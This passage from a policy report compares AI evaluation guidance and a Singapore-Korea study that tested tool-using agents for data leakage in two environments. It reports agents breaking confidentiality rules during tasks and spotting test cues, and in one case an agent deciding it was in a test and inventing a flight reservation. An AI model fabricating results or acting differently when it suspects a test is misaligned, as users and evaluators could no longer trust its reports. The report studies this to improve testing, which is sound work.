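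The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a network of public bodies that study AI testing. Its ten members include Singapore, South Korea, the EU and the United States. The network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that tests reflect the conditions of use "as far as is practical". It also warns that cues of testing threaten external validity, and asks evaluators to report whenever a model states that it is being tested. However, it does not cover tests of agents or of how models tend to behave, for which the environment often matters most.

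The network based much of this on a draft from NIST, the US standards institute. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced that draft in January 2026 as voluntary guidance on one type of test. A second NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), is more relevant to deployment. It describes a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals and a system's real-world effects. The comment period ended on 6 October 2026. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), writing for NIST, describe validated methods for checking systems after release as still "nascent".

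### The same scenarios in two environments

Singapore's institute and its Korean counterpart had already tried to build realistic tests. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) studied whether agents mishandle sensitive data during ordinary work, with no attacker involved. Each institute designed six scenarios and ran all twelve in an environment it had built, ten times with each of three models. The agents used the same kind of tool connections that companies use and had to find what they needed among irrelevant files. Another model played the user.

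In one scenario, a pushy customer asked about a late laptop and wanted to know the supplier's name and prices. In Singapore's environment, two of the models completed every part of the task in every run but also broke at least one confidentiality rule each time.

The table shows the percentage of runs in which an agent did everything correctly and safely:

| Scenarios | Model | Singapore's environment | Korea's environment |
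|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's six | A | 16.7 | 15.0 |
| Singapore's six | B | 58.3 | 35.0 |
| Singapore's six | C | 23.3 | 26.7 |
| Korea's six | A | 21.4 | 20.0 |
| Korea's six | B | 36.4 | 31.7 |
| Korea's six | C | 19.2 | 18.3 |

Five of the six pairs differ by less than five points, which is rather good for environments that two teams built separately. The sixth differs by 23 points, although the model and scenarios were the same. Environments can also differ even when their averages are close. When model C worked on Korea's scenarios in Korea's environment, the judge couldn't apply 19.1 percent of the safety criteria, usually because the agent never reached the relevant step. In Singapore's environment the figure was 2.5 percent, perhaps partly because Singapore left out eight runs that hit its length limit.

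The gap was much larger in an earlier round, which used other models and eleven scenarios. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) reports that the best model was fully correct and safe in 39.4 percent of runs in Singapore's environment and 8.2 percent in Korea's. The institute attributes the difference to the set-up and the scaffold. But in both rounds, the best model in one environment was also the best in the other. The results therefore support using such tests to choose a model more than to predict how often it will fail.

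The institutes worked to make their tests realistic because agents in earlier ones had noticed fake phone numbers and addresses such as bob@example.com. In the later round, Baek and colleagues found that agents explicitly recognised the simulation only in a flight-booking scenario. When the booking site failed to open, one agent decided it was in a "demo/test environment" and invented a reservation.

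Neither institute compared its results with the behaviour of deployed agents. The two environments also shared their scenarios, the model playing the user and the model acting as judge, so where their results agree, they may share an error that neither team could detect.

### Surroundings, interaction and checks

| Text | Similar surroundings | Comparable interaction | Check after release |
|---|---|---|---|
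| EU Code (Samwald and colleagues) | Scaffold and tools of the expected use | Partly, through the scaffold and the skill of people who misuse the model | Monitoring, with updated reports |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Data suited to the setting | Partly, through data suited to the behavioural setting; real-world tests are optional | Monitoring |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Access, memory, tools and safeguards | Users' ways of asking, and the agent's steps | Monitoring recommended |
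| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Conditions of use, as far as practical | Prompt format and style of interaction | Not covered |

Singapore's advice comes closest to covering both halves of Ascher's condition, but it has no legal force. Its recommendation to examine an agent's steps is particularly useful, because an evaluator who checks only the final result could miss that two agents use the same tools differently.

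### Objections

Realistic environments are expensive, and a small evaluator can't rebuild every system its clients use. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists both cost and external validity as principles of design, but doesn't settle what evaluators with little money should do first. Arguably, a test needs to match only the features that affect the behaviour in question, but evaluators can safely save money this way only if they know which features those are.

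The Singapore AI Safety Institute acknowledges that tests made for one deployment are also hard to compare with tests made for another. The network addresses this by keeping the scoring the same and letting the prompts and settings vary with the purpose of the test. That helps compare two models that do the same job, but it can't make a refund agent's score comparable with a medical assistant's.

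Privacy is a more serious difficulty, because the most realistic test material is what real users have typed. Singapore's institute advises evaluators to collect little data and anonymise it early. But anonymising can distort a test, and OpenAI suspected that it had distorted the forecasts for GPT-5.5. Evaluators could instead send their test to the company that holds the conversations and receive only the failure rates. They would have to trust the company to run the test properly, or send someone to watch.

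Outside evaluators often have no deployment data. The EU Code entitles them to adequate information, and its examples include the system prompt, relevant training data and past test results, but not records of use. Public conversations are a poor substitute, especially for evaluating agents. Even a model's developer may not know what other companies have built with it.

The company that deploys a system knows its own instructions, tools and customers, so it is often in the best position to run the final test. An airline can test how its system handles refunds, but nobody should rely on a model's customers to test for the risk of a major cyberattack. For such risks, the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) already requires developers to report their assumptions about how people will use a model and build it into products. The AI Office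 could ask developers to state those assumptions as percentages and report the actual figures six months later, which they could do without handing over any conversations.
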